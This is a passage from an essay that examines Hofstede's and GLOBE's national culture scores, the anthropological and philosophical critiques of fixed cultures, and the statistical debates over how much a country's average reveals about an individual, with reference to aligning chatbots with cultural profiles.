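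### Two opposite targets for Turkey

On power distance, Turkey scores 5.57 for practices, well above the midpoint of 4, and 2.41 for values, well below it. An instruction to align a chatbot with Turkish culture could therefore mean that the chatbot should respect rank or challenge it. If the junior engineer worked in Istanbul, a chatbot following the practices score would suggest waiting to speak to the manager alone, and one following the values score would suggest correcting the figure in the meeting.

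Whether Turkey scores above or below another country can also depend on which score is used. The United States scores 4.88 for power distance practices and 2.85 for values, so Turkish managers report more hierarchy than American managers but want less. A developer adapting a model from the American scores to the Turkish ones would have to raise its power distance by 0.69 points to match practices, or lower it by 0.44 points to match values.

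Regional averages hide this reversal. GLOBE places Turkey in its Middle East group, which averages 5.23 on power distance practices and 3.03 on values, above the United States on both. The GLOBE Project's *Middle East* correctly says that societies in this group want less power distance than they have and that their values score is still the highest of any region, but this description is misleading about Turkey.

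Across countries, Hofstede's power distance index correlates at 0.57 with GLOBE's practices scores and at about zero with its values scores. Someone who uses the index has therefore chosen practices over values, perhaps without noticing. A model aligned with it will tend to reflect the hierarchy that managers report rather than their wish for less of it. GLOBE's own wording can also hide this choice. For their benchmark of language models, Karinshak and colleagues took a definition from the 2004 book that covers how far people "expect and agree" that power should be unequal, but GLOBE's respondents expected much more inequality than they agreed with.

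A chatbot that follows GLOBE's values scores may not give people the advice they want, because those scores measure what people think everyone ought to want. Hofstede calls this the desirable and distinguishes it from the desired, which is what people want for themselves. The two differed at IBM. In countries where employees preferred a more directive boss for themselves, they were also more likely to agree that employees in industry should take a greater part in management's decisions. Similarly, a Turkish manager may sincerely believe that followers should question their leaders and still resent a junior engineer who does it in front of colleagues.

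The practices score is more useful for predicting that resentment, but it doesn't record behaviour. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, which is equally critical of Hofstede, objects that GLOBE's "practices" are another depiction of values rather than actions. At best, the chatbot can learn from the 5.57 what Turkish managers in three industries said about their society in the mid-1990s.

### GLOBE 2020

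The follow-up study, GLOBE 2020, set out to find out whether the cultures in the original survey had changed, and why. According to the GLOBE Project's handbook for its researchers, the study reuses the original questions and adds others, including some on trust, with a target of 300 to 500 managers per country. The handbook scheduled data collection for 2019 and 2020, followed by four major articles. The University of Victoria has since counted 143 countries as completed and more than 60,000 respondents. The GLOBE Project's press kit now lists eleven cultural dimensions, adding trust and religiosity to the original nine.

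In *The New GLOBE Project Integrative Model of Outstanding Leadership*, Cotton, Javidan and colleagues (2026) used answers from 44,971 managers and professionals in 134 societies, more than twice the original number. They tried to replicate GLOBE's earlier leadership model, then built a reconfigured one with eight dimensions. Six describe behaviour leaders should aspire to and two describe behaviour to avoid, and every society has a score on all eight. The University of Bamberg's *What makes an outstanding leader?* reports that strategic, visionary leadership and team-oriented leadership contribute most to outstanding leadership across the 134 societies, and that self-serving leadership does the most to prevent it.

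These scores describe what people think makes a leader outstanding. They do not update the practices and values scores on the cultural dimensions, so a developer can't use them to replace Turkey's 5.57 and 2.41. New cultural scores would also test the time-lag explanation. If values become practices a generation later, Turkish managers should now report less power distance than they did in the 1990s. But a lower score could also come from a change in who answered rather than a change in the culture, because the new survey is open to managers from any industry and, where necessary, from multinational firms, and its target share of women is higher.

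## 1991–2011: anthropologists and philosophers argue against fixed cultures

Hofstede and the GLOBE team disagreed about how to measure national cultures, but both assumed that a society has a culture and that a sample of employees or managers can report on it. From the early 1990s, anthropologists and philosophers attacked this view. Most of them objected to how ethnographers, feminists, governments and courts talked about culture, and were not writing about surveys.

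Anthropologists and philosophers raised the descriptive objection that cultures are not bounded, uniform and unchanging. They also objected, on moral and political grounds, that describing cultures this way gives some members power over others. The same authors often make both objections, but the two need different evidence, and a reader can accept either without the other.

### Anthropology and the making of difference

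In *Writing Against Culture* (1991), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod argued that anthropology helps produce the differences it describes. Anthropologists traditionally studied people unlike themselves and used the concept of culture to explain the difference. She therefore called culture "the essential tool for making other". An ethnographer who writes about how "the Bedouin" live makes the line between them and the reader look natural, although the ethnographer chose where to draw it.

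Abu-Lughod began with people who do not fit on either side of such a line. Their national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, foreign education or parentage, and she called them "halfies". A halfie anthropologist who studies a parent's society is not clearly an outsider or an insider.

To counter the claims that cultures are bounded, shared by all their members and fixed over time, Abu-Lughod proposed writing about particular people. She would describe how one man and his three wives lived together in an Egyptian Bedouin community she had known for a decade, rather than report that the community practises polygyny, as an anthropologist might normally do. Their memories and quarrels would show people making choices and arguing about them, whereas a general statement shows only a rule that everyone seems to follow. This method cannot show how most households live, which is what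 a survey is for.

In *Beyond Culture* (1992), Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson questioned the habit of dividing the world into separate spaces, each with its own society, nation and culture. Scoring cultures by country assumes this division.

After the American invasion of Afghanistan, Abu-Lughod turned to the claim that culture causes behaviour. In *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002) she recalled journalists asking her what Muslim women believe and what Islam allows them to do. She suggested replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" or "Jewish" to see how odd the questions were. They also drew attention away from the wars, governments and foreign interventions that had shaped Afghan women's lives.

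### How sati became a tradition

In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, the philosopher Uma Narayan (1998) found the same habit among feminists who were trying to avoid it. Earlier feminists had often treated the problems of privileged Western women as the problems of all women. Later feminists paid more attention to differences, but some did so by generalising about "Indian women" or "Third World women" instead. One of Narayan's examples is sati, the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre.

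Sati was never widespread, as the Center for History and New Media notes. It became a symbol of Indian culture largely through an early nineteenth-century dispute over whether the British should ban it. Colonial officials wanted to know whether Hinduism required the practice, so they asked Brahmin scholars what the scriptures said. Indian reformers and conservatives then argued from scripture too. In *Contentious Traditions*, the historian Lata Mani concludes that the controversy was about how to define Hindu tradition and what a colonial state should do, and that the women who burned were marginal to it. By the time the British banned sati in 1829, both sides were using an uncommon practice to define Hinduism.

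The process can repeat itself. In 1987 a young woman named Roop Kanwar died on her husband's pyre, and people disputed whether she had gone willingly. An account from the Association for Asian Studies describes how press reports, video footage and souvenir photomontage postcards presented the event as part of a supposedly ancient tradition.

Narayan also described what she called selective labelling. Every community changes constantly, but those with power decide which changes count as adaptation and which as betrayal. Men may take up Western clothes, cars and office jobs without being accused of abandoning their culture, while a woman who asks for an equal share of an inheritance is told she has become Westernised. Others can then dismiss her demand as foreign without answering it.

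Narayan argues mainly against the claim that cultures are fixed, using history as evidence. The sati case also weakens the claim that culture explains what people do, because the argument about sati partly created the "tradition". The legal scholar Leti Volpp develops that point in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*. She objects that people treat women's subordination as integral only to certain cultures, which hides the other forces that affect minority women's lives.

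### The "Asian values" debate

In the 1990s several governments argued for cultural difference. The Carnegie Council's *Refocusing the Human Rights Debate in East Asia* (1995) describes the Bangkok Declaration of April 1993 as stating East Asian governments' official objections to international human rights. At the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna later that year, Singapore's foreign minister warned against using universalism to deny diversity. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said individuals must put the state's rights before their own. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, was the best-known advocate of "Asian values", which supposedly gave order and discipline more weight than Western values did.

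The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, questioned whether Asia was a unit at all. It had about 60% of the world's people, and he thought no set of values distinguished them all from everyone else. Even single countries were mixed. An almanac he cited listed 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among 124 million Japanese, so at least 81 million people were counted as both.

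Sen accepted that this did not settle the matter, because very different societies can have something in common. Asian countries might, for instance, all treat elderly parents better than Western countries do. He turned to history to find out whether they shared a distrust of freedom.

Confucius, whom defenders of Asian values liked to cite, advised a follower who asked how to serve a prince, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." A junior engineer in Singapore could cite that to justify correcting the manager, though the manager could cite Confucius's advice to speak softly under a bad government. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved across his empire urging tolerance of other people's sects. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar ordered that nobody should suffer interference on account of religion.

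Sen argued that the modern idea of liberty has several parts, and that older traditions in both Asia and Europe contain some of them without the rest. He therefore did not present these men as modern liberals. Akbar, for example, also wanted young Hindu women who had left home for Muslim lovers to be returned to their fathers by force. Aristotle valued freedom but did not extend it to women or slaves. Kautilya, who wrote about government in India in the same century as Aristotle, objected to enslaving members of the upper classes but accepted the slavery of people already enslaved.

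This is good evidence against the claims that a culture is uniform and that its values have never changed, but it has little bearing on averages. Ashoka's inscriptions would be irrelevant to a survey finding that Singaporeans defer to authority more than Swedes do.

Sen also made an argument that does not depend on history. The rights in question were those of Asians. If a Singaporean has a claim to speak freely, that claim is no weaker because Western politicians also favour free speech, or because Singapore has good reason to resist Western domination.

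In his 2006 book *Identity and Violence*, Sen argued against the assumption that each person belongs to one culture above all. As a child in Dhaka in 1944, during riots between Hindus and Muslims, he saw a Muslim day labourer named Kader Mia stagger through the gate of Sen's family home with knife wounds, from which he later died. Kader Mia had gone to look for work in a mainly Hindu area because his family had nothing to eat. His attackers saw him only as a Muslim, although he was also a poor man, a father and a labourer. Sen's objection to bounded cultures starts from the individual, who belongs to several groups at once and must be free to decide how much each identity matters.

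### Who speaks for a culture

In *The Claims of Culture* (2002), the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued that members of a culture dispute its boundaries. She attributed tidy descriptions of cultures to outsiders, who see a coherent whole because they want to understand or control the group. In her view, insiders know their traditions through stories they disagree about.

One of Benhabib's cases began in 1989, when a school in Creil, near Paris, excluded three Muslim girls who would not take off their headscarves. Politicians and intellectuals argued about what the scarf meant for Islam and for the French Republic. The girls had little part in the debate, even though the scarf's meaning may have been changing as they wore it, from a religious duty to a gesture of defiance. Benhabib thought the authorities should have asked them to explain their reasons publicly. She also argued that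 nobody should be assigned to a cultural group merely by birth, and that members must be free to leave.

Benhabib's opponents did not defend uniform cultures. Kompridis (2006), in *The unsettled and unsettling claims of culture*, disputed the moral conclusions she drew from cultural mixing. Her argument does have a gap, because a thoroughly mixed way of life may still deserve protection. A comment published by the University of Halle put Benhabib's own question back to her: if people are to learn about one another through the stories they tell about themselves, who has the power to create those stories, and do others give them an equal hearing?

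Phillips's fourth meaning of essentialism is the policing of a category by telling people they are not "really" Indian, working class or Muslim because they lack some supposedly defining trait. She calls this a kind of "categorical coercion" and considers it the most clearly wrong of the four. It begins when a generalisation fails, as when someone says that Muslims do not tolerate unbelievers and a tolerant Muslim objects. The speaker can then keep the generalisation by denying that the objector is a real Muslim.

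Phillips also criticizes views closer to the claims that members of a culture are all alike and that culture makes them act as they do. She discusses European rules that kept out foreign spouses until both partners had reached 18, 21 or 24, which governments justified as protection against forced marriage. She accepts that families force some young people to marry, but objects that the rules treat all young people from certain minorities as unable to resist their parents, when many know exactly what they are choosing.

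### Why accurate averages do not settle the moral question

Suppose an accurate survey finds that 90% of a community think a daughter should accept the husband her parents choose. If a school counsellor tells a daughter who wants to refuse that refusing is not done in her culture, the counsellor is taking the parents' side, even though the statistic is correct.

The survey cannot justify that advice, because the fact that 90 people share an opinion does not give them authority over the other ten. The ten are also the people most likely to need a counsellor. Some of the 90 may have agreed because disagreeing has bad consequences for them. In that case the survey result reflects the pressure on them, and the counsellor adds to it. If the community then decides that the ten are no longer real members, the next survey will find 100 in 100, and the policing that Phillips describes will have made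 the generalisation true.

This is why the moral objection holds even if every country score is correct, and critics have since directed it at AI systems that follow such scores. But Phillips repeats the philosopher Ian Hacking's warning that exposing the function of a claim does not refute it. Governments' use of "Asian values" to excuse repression does not show that Asians and Europeans have the same values on average. Rejecting a score as false still requires evidence about the people it describes.

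Ignoring differences can also do harm. Phillips observes that if everyone is assumed to be fundamentally the same, minorities may seem to lose nothing by adopting the majority's ways. She also accepts some uses of group statistics. She would let police and social workers list risk factors for forced marriage so that help reaches the people likely to need it, though she warns that such lists easily turn into stereotypes. On this view, an average can be a reason to offer a young woman information, but no one can infer from it what she wants or whether her marriage is genuine.

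Phillips quotes Narayan's rule for such cases, which is to examine both how accurate a generalisation is and how politically useful or risky it is. This is more demanding than a ban on generalising, because someone has to examine each generalisation. It also leaves room for disagreement about how inaccurate a useful generalisation may be.

### Essentialism as a strategy

Critics of essentialism face a difficulty because political movements need to speak for groups. A feminist who denies that women share an essence still has to make demands on behalf of women. In 1988 the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak proposed that a movement might use such a category strategically while admitting that it cannot be defended in theory. She was writing about the Subaltern Studies group, historians who tried to recover the outlook of Indian rebels from documents written by the people suppressing them. To write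 of a single "rebel consciousness" was an exaggeration, but without it the rebels would have appeared only as their suppressors described them.

Strategic essentialists publicly claim that all members of a group share something, without holding that the claim is true. Spivak later distanced herself from what she saw as misuses of the idea. The risk is that members forget they are exaggerating. Phillips points out that radical groups often spend much of their energy deciding who truly belongs. Kurzwelly, Rapport and Spiegel (2020), in *Encountering, Explaining and Refuting Essentialism*, go further and call essentialism pernicious even when it is used to fight oppression.

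Spivak defends the strategy for people with little power who need a common name to make a claim. That defence does little to justify a consultant's or researcher's use of country scores, because the scores let outsiders describe people who have not asked to be described.

Sometimes, though, people adopt the categories that outsiders apply to them. The anthropologist Gerd Baumann found that politicians in Southall, west London, sorted its population into Sikhs, Hindus, Muslims, African Caribbeans and whites. Many older residents identified more with Punjab, Gujarat or one Caribbean island, and some younger ones with a new "Asian" identity that cut across religions. Baumann thought the five groups were misleading, but because residents used them too, he did not think an anthropologist could simply dismiss them as false.

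The political theorist Iris Marion Young proposed a way to speak of women collectively without assuming they share an essence. She borrowed Jean-Paul Sartre's distinction between a group, whose members knowingly pursue a common purpose, and a series, whose members only share a position. People waiting for a bus form a series because they depend on the same timetable, and they may become a group if the bus fails to come and they decide to complain. Similarly, laws, jobs and expectations may constrain women as women, whatever each of them believes or feels about it.

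### Patten's account: a shared upbringing without shared values

The political theorist Alan Patten applied a similar idea to culture in *Rethinking Culture* (2011). He accepts the descriptive objection but argues that it left defenders of minority cultures with a dilemma. If a culture is a set of beliefs that all its members and nobody else hold, hardly any group has one. If it is something looser, its defenders need to explain how to tell one culture from another, and how to tell a culture that has changed from one that has disappeared. Otherwise it is unclear what a policy of protecting cultures should protect. Patten complains that Phillips herself speaks of majority and minority cultural groups without saying what makes them so.

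He answers that people share a culture to the extent that the same formative conditions have shaped them and different conditions have shaped others. These conditions include families, schools, workplaces, the media and language. He compares this with biology, where many scientists define a species by its separate line of descent. They don't define it by a list of traits because members of one species vary too much and resemble other species too much.

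Patten's test case is Misael, a celebrated archer of the Machiguenga people in the Peruvian Amazon, who moved his family to a river port because it had a better school. His children would grow up among Spanish speakers, with teachers and later employers from outside their people. John Terborgh, who first told the story, thought the Machiguenga's culture was being lost because the children would no longer shoot, speak or think as their father did. Critics replied that the Machiguenga had been changing for centuries, through contact with Incas, missionaries and rubber companies. Patten agrees with Terborgh that the culture is being lost, but his reason is that the Machiguenga no longer control how the next generation is brought up.

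Quebec is the opposite case. Its values and institutions changed dramatically during the Quiet Revolution, but French-speaking Quebecers had raised the generation that made the changes, and that generation raised the next. Patten therefore holds that the culture continued, even though people abandoned many of their beliefs.

Patten thus gives up the claims that members of a culture share values and that a culture stays the same. He expects people to respond to a common upbringing as differently as siblings do, some with devotion and others with irony or revolt. A single set of institutions can also treat men and women differently, which creates unequal roles within one culture, not two cultures. He also loosens the boundaries between cultures, so a person can be Western, American and Californian at once. He still thinks that institutions shape what people believe, but not that a common culture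 makes its members act alike. He concedes that his account may remain essentialist in a weak sense, because members share one property, their common formation.

Patten's account makes it hard to decide what counts as a separate culture. Families, towns and American states all shape people, so there might be millions of cultures. Patten replies that an influence counts only if it is strong enough to matter morally. The number of cultures then depends partly on the questions people ask, much as Hofstede said that dimensions are constructs. The account also seems slightly circular. Patten says that members of a culture control a school if most of its teachers and decision-makers belong to that culture, or if many of its pupils come from families that do. One must therefore know who belongs to a culture before checking whether it is surviving.

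Hofstede also traced culture to upbringing, but he thought parents passed on a stable set of values. If Patten is right, a national profile cannot identify a culture. Quebec's scores could have changed on every dimension during the Quiet Revolution while its culture continued. Misael's children could answer all 24 questions in VSM 2013 exactly as their father would and still belong to a different culture. Anyone who wanted to help the Machiguenga keep their culture would have to ask who runs the school and what language the teachers speak.

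## 2002–2021: critics and defenders test the country scores

Few of the anthropologists and philosophers who criticised the idea of fixed cultures had examined a questionnaire, but Brendan McSweeney examined Hofstede's. In January 2002 he published a long critique in the journal *Human Relations*, subtitled "A triumph of faith – a failure of analysis". He identified the assumptions needed to infer national cultures from surveys of IBM's staff and argued that they were false.

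### McSweeney's attack

The survey collected 116,000 questionnaires, but few people answered in some countries. McSweeney pointed out that only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents and that 15 had fewer than 200. In Pakistan, 37 employees answered in the first round and 70 in the second.

He didn't think larger samples would have solved the problem, because all the respondents worked for one firm. Hofstede's matched samples isolate the effect of nationality only if company, occupation and nation each have a separate effect on a person's values. If IBM was an ordinary employer in Germany but hired mainly graduates from wealthy families in Pakistan, the difference between the two subsidiaries would partly reflect whom the company hired. Comparing people with the same job titles wouldn't remove that effect.

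McSweeney also saw a dilemma in generalizing from these employees to a whole nation. If all Pakistanis share one culture, a few dozen employees are enough to reveal it, but that assumes what the survey was supposed to find out. If Pakistanis differ from one another, IBM's employees may be far from the national average.

Finally, McSweeney criticized the use of the questionnaire to measure culture. An employee who tells the company that free time is extremely important may be expressing a lifelong value or complaining about overtime. Even a sincere answer about work may not apply outside work. He returned to this point in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, where he observed that the most talkative child at breakfast is not necessarily the most talkative in class.

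### Hofstede's reply

Hofstede found the article abrasive and complained that it ignored his main evidence, the more than 400 correlations between his scores and data from outside IBM. He also listed four large replications, each covering 15 to 32 countries, which had surveyed national elites, employees of other organisations, airline pilots and consumers.

Hofstede answered the objection about using a single firm by repeating that matched samples were enough to measure differences between countries. He agreed that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but said they were usually the only ones available and "better than nothing". He also agreed that surveys should not be the only method, but added that if McSweeney was right about questionnaires, the same criticism applied to every cross-cultural study that averages people's answers. He accepts in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept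 of culture* that researchers shouldn't always take such answers literally.

The correlations are good evidence that the scores aren't just noise, because random numbers would not keep matching income inequality or the answers of airline pilots. But a correlation across 40 countries can hold even if several scores are badly wrong, so it doesn't show that Pakistan's score is right. The total of 400 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many correlations researchers looked for and didn't find. Hofstede himself said that replications usually confirm most but not all of the dimensions, and that the ones they confirm vary from study to study.

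Hofstede's most surprising answer was that McSweeney had less to attack than he thought, because culture, values and dimensions don't exist. They were constructs, he said, and researchers should drop them once they stopped helping to explain and predict behaviour. He used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" in large letters at the first session of a new class. He added that culture is redundant in many practical cases because economic, political or institutional factors explain more.

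### Whether the reply answers the charge of essentialism

In this reply, Hofstede answers the accusation that he mistook a statistical scale for a real object. He also greatly weakens the claim that cultures are bounded, since he defends using national borders only as a convenience. His argument does not require everyone in a country to share its values.

The reply is much weaker on the claim that cultures are fixed. In the same article, Hofstede defended his old data by saying the dimensions probably had "centuries-old roots". *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* quotes a 2005 book in which he and his son Gert Jan Hofstede called national values "as hard as a country's geographic position".

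Hofstede was also inconsistent about causes. He denied believing that national culture alone determines what people do, and said his correlations implied nothing about causality. Yet he compared the "mental programs" in people's heads to forces in physics, which physicists can't see but infer from the movement of objects. Physicists also say that forces cause this movement, so calling culture a construct in this sense still treats it as a cause of behaviour. The 2001 edition of *Culture's Consequences* also says that the dimensions affect how people think, feel and act.

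### A test on strikes

Critics can test the dimensions' usefulness by checking their predictions. In *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little*, McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou (2016) chose one that Hofstede had repeated in several books. He wrote that people in masculine countries such as Ireland, Britain and the United States like to settle industrial conflicts by a good fight, while those in feminine countries such as Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden prefer compromise. The researchers compared this claim with the working days lost to labour disputes each year per 1,000 employees.

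| Country, from most to least masculine | Days lost, 1996–2000 | Days lost, 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 91 | 30 |
| Great Britain | 21 | 26 |
| United States | 61 | 13 |
| Denmark | 296 | 36 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 12 |
| Sweden | 9 | 34 |

If masculinity predicted conflict, the numbers in each column would fall from top to bottom. Only one of the twelve positions in the two rankings was correct, that of the United States in 1996–2000. The researchers also tried an easier test, whether the three masculine countries had more disputes than the three feminine ones. This held in one year out of ten. A similar prediction from power distance also failed.

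The count of eleven errors out of twelve overstates the case against Hofstede. Without Denmark, the masculine countries did lose more days to strikes than the feminine ones in 1996–2000, and one very large dispute can dominate a small country's average. Strikes also depend on labour law and on how unions bargain, so they are an imperfect measure of how people feel about conflict. But Hofstede chose these six countries as his illustration, and in 2001–2005 Sweden, the least masculine of them, lost more days than any of the three masculine ones. This prediction should have been checked before it appeared in several books, even if many of his others hold.

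### How much a country tells us about a person

The dispute over whether people in a country share its values is partly statistical. Researchers can divide the variance in people's answers, which measures how spread out they are, into differences between countries and differences among people in the same country. Country would explain 100% of the variance if all Danes gave one answer and all Malaysians another, and none of it if both countries had the same mix of answers.

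Hofstede reported in 1980 that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in the IBM answers. Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang re-analysed his data in 2005 and found between 1% and 7%, depending on the question. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* cites another review that put the figure for individualism at 1.2%. About 95% or more of the variation was therefore among people in the same country.

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's first four dimensions and sorted the results into 32 countries and regions. They found that a larger share of the variance lay between countries, from 16% to 21% depending on the dimension.

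Percentages of variance are easier to picture by comparing two people, each chosen at random from a different country. Suppose one country's average is one between-country standard deviation above the world average and the other's is one below. (A standard deviation is the square root of the variance and a common measure of typical distance from the average.) How often does the person from the country with the higher average have the higher score?

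The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every country and that the total variance is 1. If country explains 20% of the variance, the between-country standard deviation is √0.20 = 0.45, and the two averages, which are two of these standard deviations apart, differ by 0.89. The variance within each country is the remaining 0.80, so the difference between two people, one from each country, has a standard deviation of √(0.80 + 0.80) = 1.26. The gap between the averages is 0.71 times that spread, which gives a 76% probability that a random person from the higher-scoring country scores above a random person from the lower-scoring one.

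| Variance explained by country | Gap between the two averages | Spread of the difference between two people | Person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 1.26 | 76% of the time |
| 4.2% | 0.41 | 1.38 | 62% of the time |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Denmark and Malaysia are much further apart on power distance than most pairs of countries. If each is two standard deviations from the world average instead of one, and country explains 4.2% of the variance, a randomly chosen Malaysian would still score lower than a randomly chosen Dane 28% of the time.

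### Why 20% and 4.2% are not rival estimates

Each data point Taras and colleagues used was the average of a sample, such as a group of nurses or students, rather than one person's answers. Their 16–21% therefore does not describe how individuals differ. The 76% in the table is what would follow if it did.

Averaging normally makes countries look more distinct, because the differences among individuals partly cancel out. Suppose country explains 4.2% of the variance among individuals, and researchers average the scores of 50 randomly sampled people from each country. Averaging reduces the variance within countries from 0.958 to 0.958 ÷ 50 = 0.019, so country explains 0.042 ÷ (0.042 + 0.019), or about 69%, of the variance among sample averages.

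Taras and colleagues found less than a third of that, so samples from the same country differed far more than chance would produce. Some of the excess probably comes from different questionnaires and translations, but much of it may come from who answered and when. For power distance, sorting the samples into seven occupational groups, from workers to top managers, accounted for about 50% of the variance. For masculinity, occupation accounted for less of the variance than country did, 12.8% against 18.5%. The junior engineer's problem is about rank, so a chatbot might learn more from the engineer's job than from the country.

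The same study reports that economic freedom, corruption and long-term unemployment sorted the samples better than country did. But these are national statistics, so they regroup countries instead of dividing the people within them. The comparison relies partly on the F-statistic, which rises with sample size. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, warns against treating the statistic as a measure of how large a difference is.

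The 4.2% is based on answers to survey questions, and a person might answer differently a week later. This instability counts as variation within countries, so a more reliable measure would probably give country a larger share. The chance that the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher may therefore be above 62%, but no evidence here suggests it is close to certainty.

Gerhart also separates the effect of a country from the effect of its culture. Countries also differ in their laws, wealth and labour markets, so national culture could explain at most as much as country does. In GLOBE's data, country explained 23% of the variance in organisations' average practices, but the scores for national culture explained only 6%. He doesn't dismiss the 6%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, comparable to that of some tests employers use to select staff. But it leaves 94%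 of the variance between organisations unexplained, which weakens the GLOBE team's claim that organisations mirror their societies. A chatbot told only that the engineer works in Malaysia therefore has little information about practices in the engineer's office.

### The defence of national averages

In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) reject the conclusion that nations are poor units for studying culture. They argue that culture is by definition collective, so variation among individuals is the wrong thing to look at. Averaging removes random noise and leaves a nation's central tendency, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation".

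The calculation above supports part of this argument. Averaging answers over random samples of 50 people raises the country share from 4.2% to 69% without any change in what people believe. A researcher comparing the average answers of towns or provinces may therefore find that nationality matters a great deal, while someone advising a single employee finds that it matters little. Michael Minkov and Hofstede reported such a pattern in 2012, finding that regions tended to group together by nation.

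But averaging removes only the differences that cancel out. A town's average mixes clerks and directors together, which may be why towns in one country look similar, but the two groups still disagree. That disagreement would matter greatly to a clerk who received advice suited to a director.

*On “Nationology”* also compares national culture to a gravitational field, in which a nation's central tendency, among other forces, draws individuals into its orbit as they grow up. This is more flexible than saying that everyone shares one culture, since people can orbit at different distances. But it still claims that national culture shapes individuals' values, which is harder to prove than that those values cluster around a national average. Points in any bell-shaped distribution cluster around their average, whether or not anything pulls them there. Better evidence of a pull would be migrants'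 values moving towards those of their new country, with other influences held constant.

Taras and colleagues could accept that culture is collective by definition and still ask why the collective should be a nation rather than a profession or a social class.

### From national scores to individuals

Critics and defenders agree that nobody should infer a person's values from a country's score. Hofstede and the GLOBE team both warned against it. In 2012 Paul Brewer and Sunil Venaik showed that people did it anyway in journal articles, textbooks and training courses. They found that even Hofstede and GLOBE did it when defining the dimensions and discussing their findings. For example, readers can easily mistake uncertainty avoidance for a personality trait when its definition refers to how uncomfortable people feel.

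McSweeney's *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* supports its argument with an older example. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson compared illiteracy and foreign birth in the United States. Foreign-born people were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12. Across states, however, the correlation was −0.53, because immigrants tended to settle in states where most people could read. Someone who saw only the state averages would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than people born in the country.

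McSweeney also retells how the chairman of DaimlerChrysler decided against appointing a Japanese manager to run a plant in India because he believed that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" did not go together. The manager was a Buddhist with an American business degree, and most of the plant's workers were Muslims. Even accurate descriptions of Shinto and Hindu values would have been useless, because they described neither the manager nor most of the workers.

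McSweeney draws a stronger conclusion from such errors, that national culture has no causal power at all, since only individuals act and "averages are not causes". He is right about averages, but it doesn't follow that other people's values have no effect. If most people in an office expect juniors to keep quiet, the engineer may suffer for speaking up, even without sharing that expectation. McSweeney concedes something similar when he writes that families, laws and institutions alter outcomes in ways that a study of isolated individuals can't explain. But the engineer would need to know about this particular office, and the national average is weak evidence about it.

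### The reliability of VSM 2013

These arguments concern what the published scores mean. Gerlach and Eriksson examined a separate problem, whether Hofstede's current questionnaire can still produce those scores. They tested three of its six scales on 22,863 people in 57 countries, using data from 2019 and 2020.

Gerlach and Eriksson first calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a scale's questions vary together, in this case across countries. If four questions all measure power distance, countries that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Researchers usually want an alpha above 0.70, which for four questions requires an average correlation of about 0.37 between them. Gerlach and Eriksson then compared the new country scores with the published ones.

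| Scale | Alpha, all respondents | Average correlation between questions, calculated from alpha | Alpha, female students aged 18–28 | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The questions on individualism were practically unrelated. The negative alpha for power distance is worse, because a country leaning towards high power distance on one question leaned, on average, slightly towards low power distance on the others. Such answers partly cancel out when added together, and the total has no clear meaning.

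The correlations with the published scores were also weak. The two sets of scores shared about 3% of their variance (the squared correlation) for power distance, 5% for individualism and 8% for indulgence. With around 50 countries, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero.

Only one of the four power distance questions, on whether organisations should avoid giving a subordinate two bosses, correlated reasonably well with the published scores (0.54). It is also the only one that resembles a question from the original scale. The question closest to the engineer's problem, on how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, had a correlation of 0.14, so the published scores are almost no help in predicting how these respondents answered it.

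Hofstede had faced similar results in 2001, when Paul Spector and colleagues found poor and sometimes negative alphas for the 1994 version of his questionnaire in 23 countries. Hofstede replied that the questionnaire must be reliable because the country scores were valid, and suggested that badly matched samples had caused the low alphas. Gerlach and Eriksson tested that explanation by repeating the analysis on 8,620 female students of similar age. The alphas rose a little but stayed far below 0.70.

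Students are still an unusual group to ask about bosses, because many had probably never had a full-time job. They made up 79% of the respondents, and most came from cities. To check whether the samples could detect national differences, the researchers compared the respondents' answers on a different topic, personal autonomy, with those of representative national samples in the World Values Survey. The correlation across 46 countries was 0.65, which shows that the students were not completely untypical, though they may not have understood questions about management as experienced employees would.

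The age of the published scores is another possible explanation, since many are about fifty years older than the new answers. Gerlach and Eriksson also used newer scores, which Taras and colleagues had compiled from studies published before 2012. With these, the correlation rose to 0.41 for individualism but was only 0.14 for power distance. Cultural change might explain part of the mismatch on individualism, but it cannot explain why answers to the questions on each scale are inconsistent with one another.

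Gerlach and Eriksson advise researchers to use other instruments. Their result is a serious problem for anyone who gives the current questionnaire to a language model, as Masoud and colleagues did. On at least three scales, a model that answered exactly as people do would still receive scores with little connection to the published ones. The result doesn't prove that the original IBM scores were wrong, because the first power distance scale had an alpha of 0.84 and contained mostly different questions.

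### Minkov's revision

Some of the most damaging evidence came from Minkov, a defender of national culture who wrote the VSM 2013 manual with Hofstede and was one of the researchers behind the gravity argument. In 2021 he and Anneli Kaasa published a test of Hofstede's model "following his own approach". According to Gerlach and Eriksson, the test did not replicate the masculinity and uncertainty avoidance dimensions across 47 countries.

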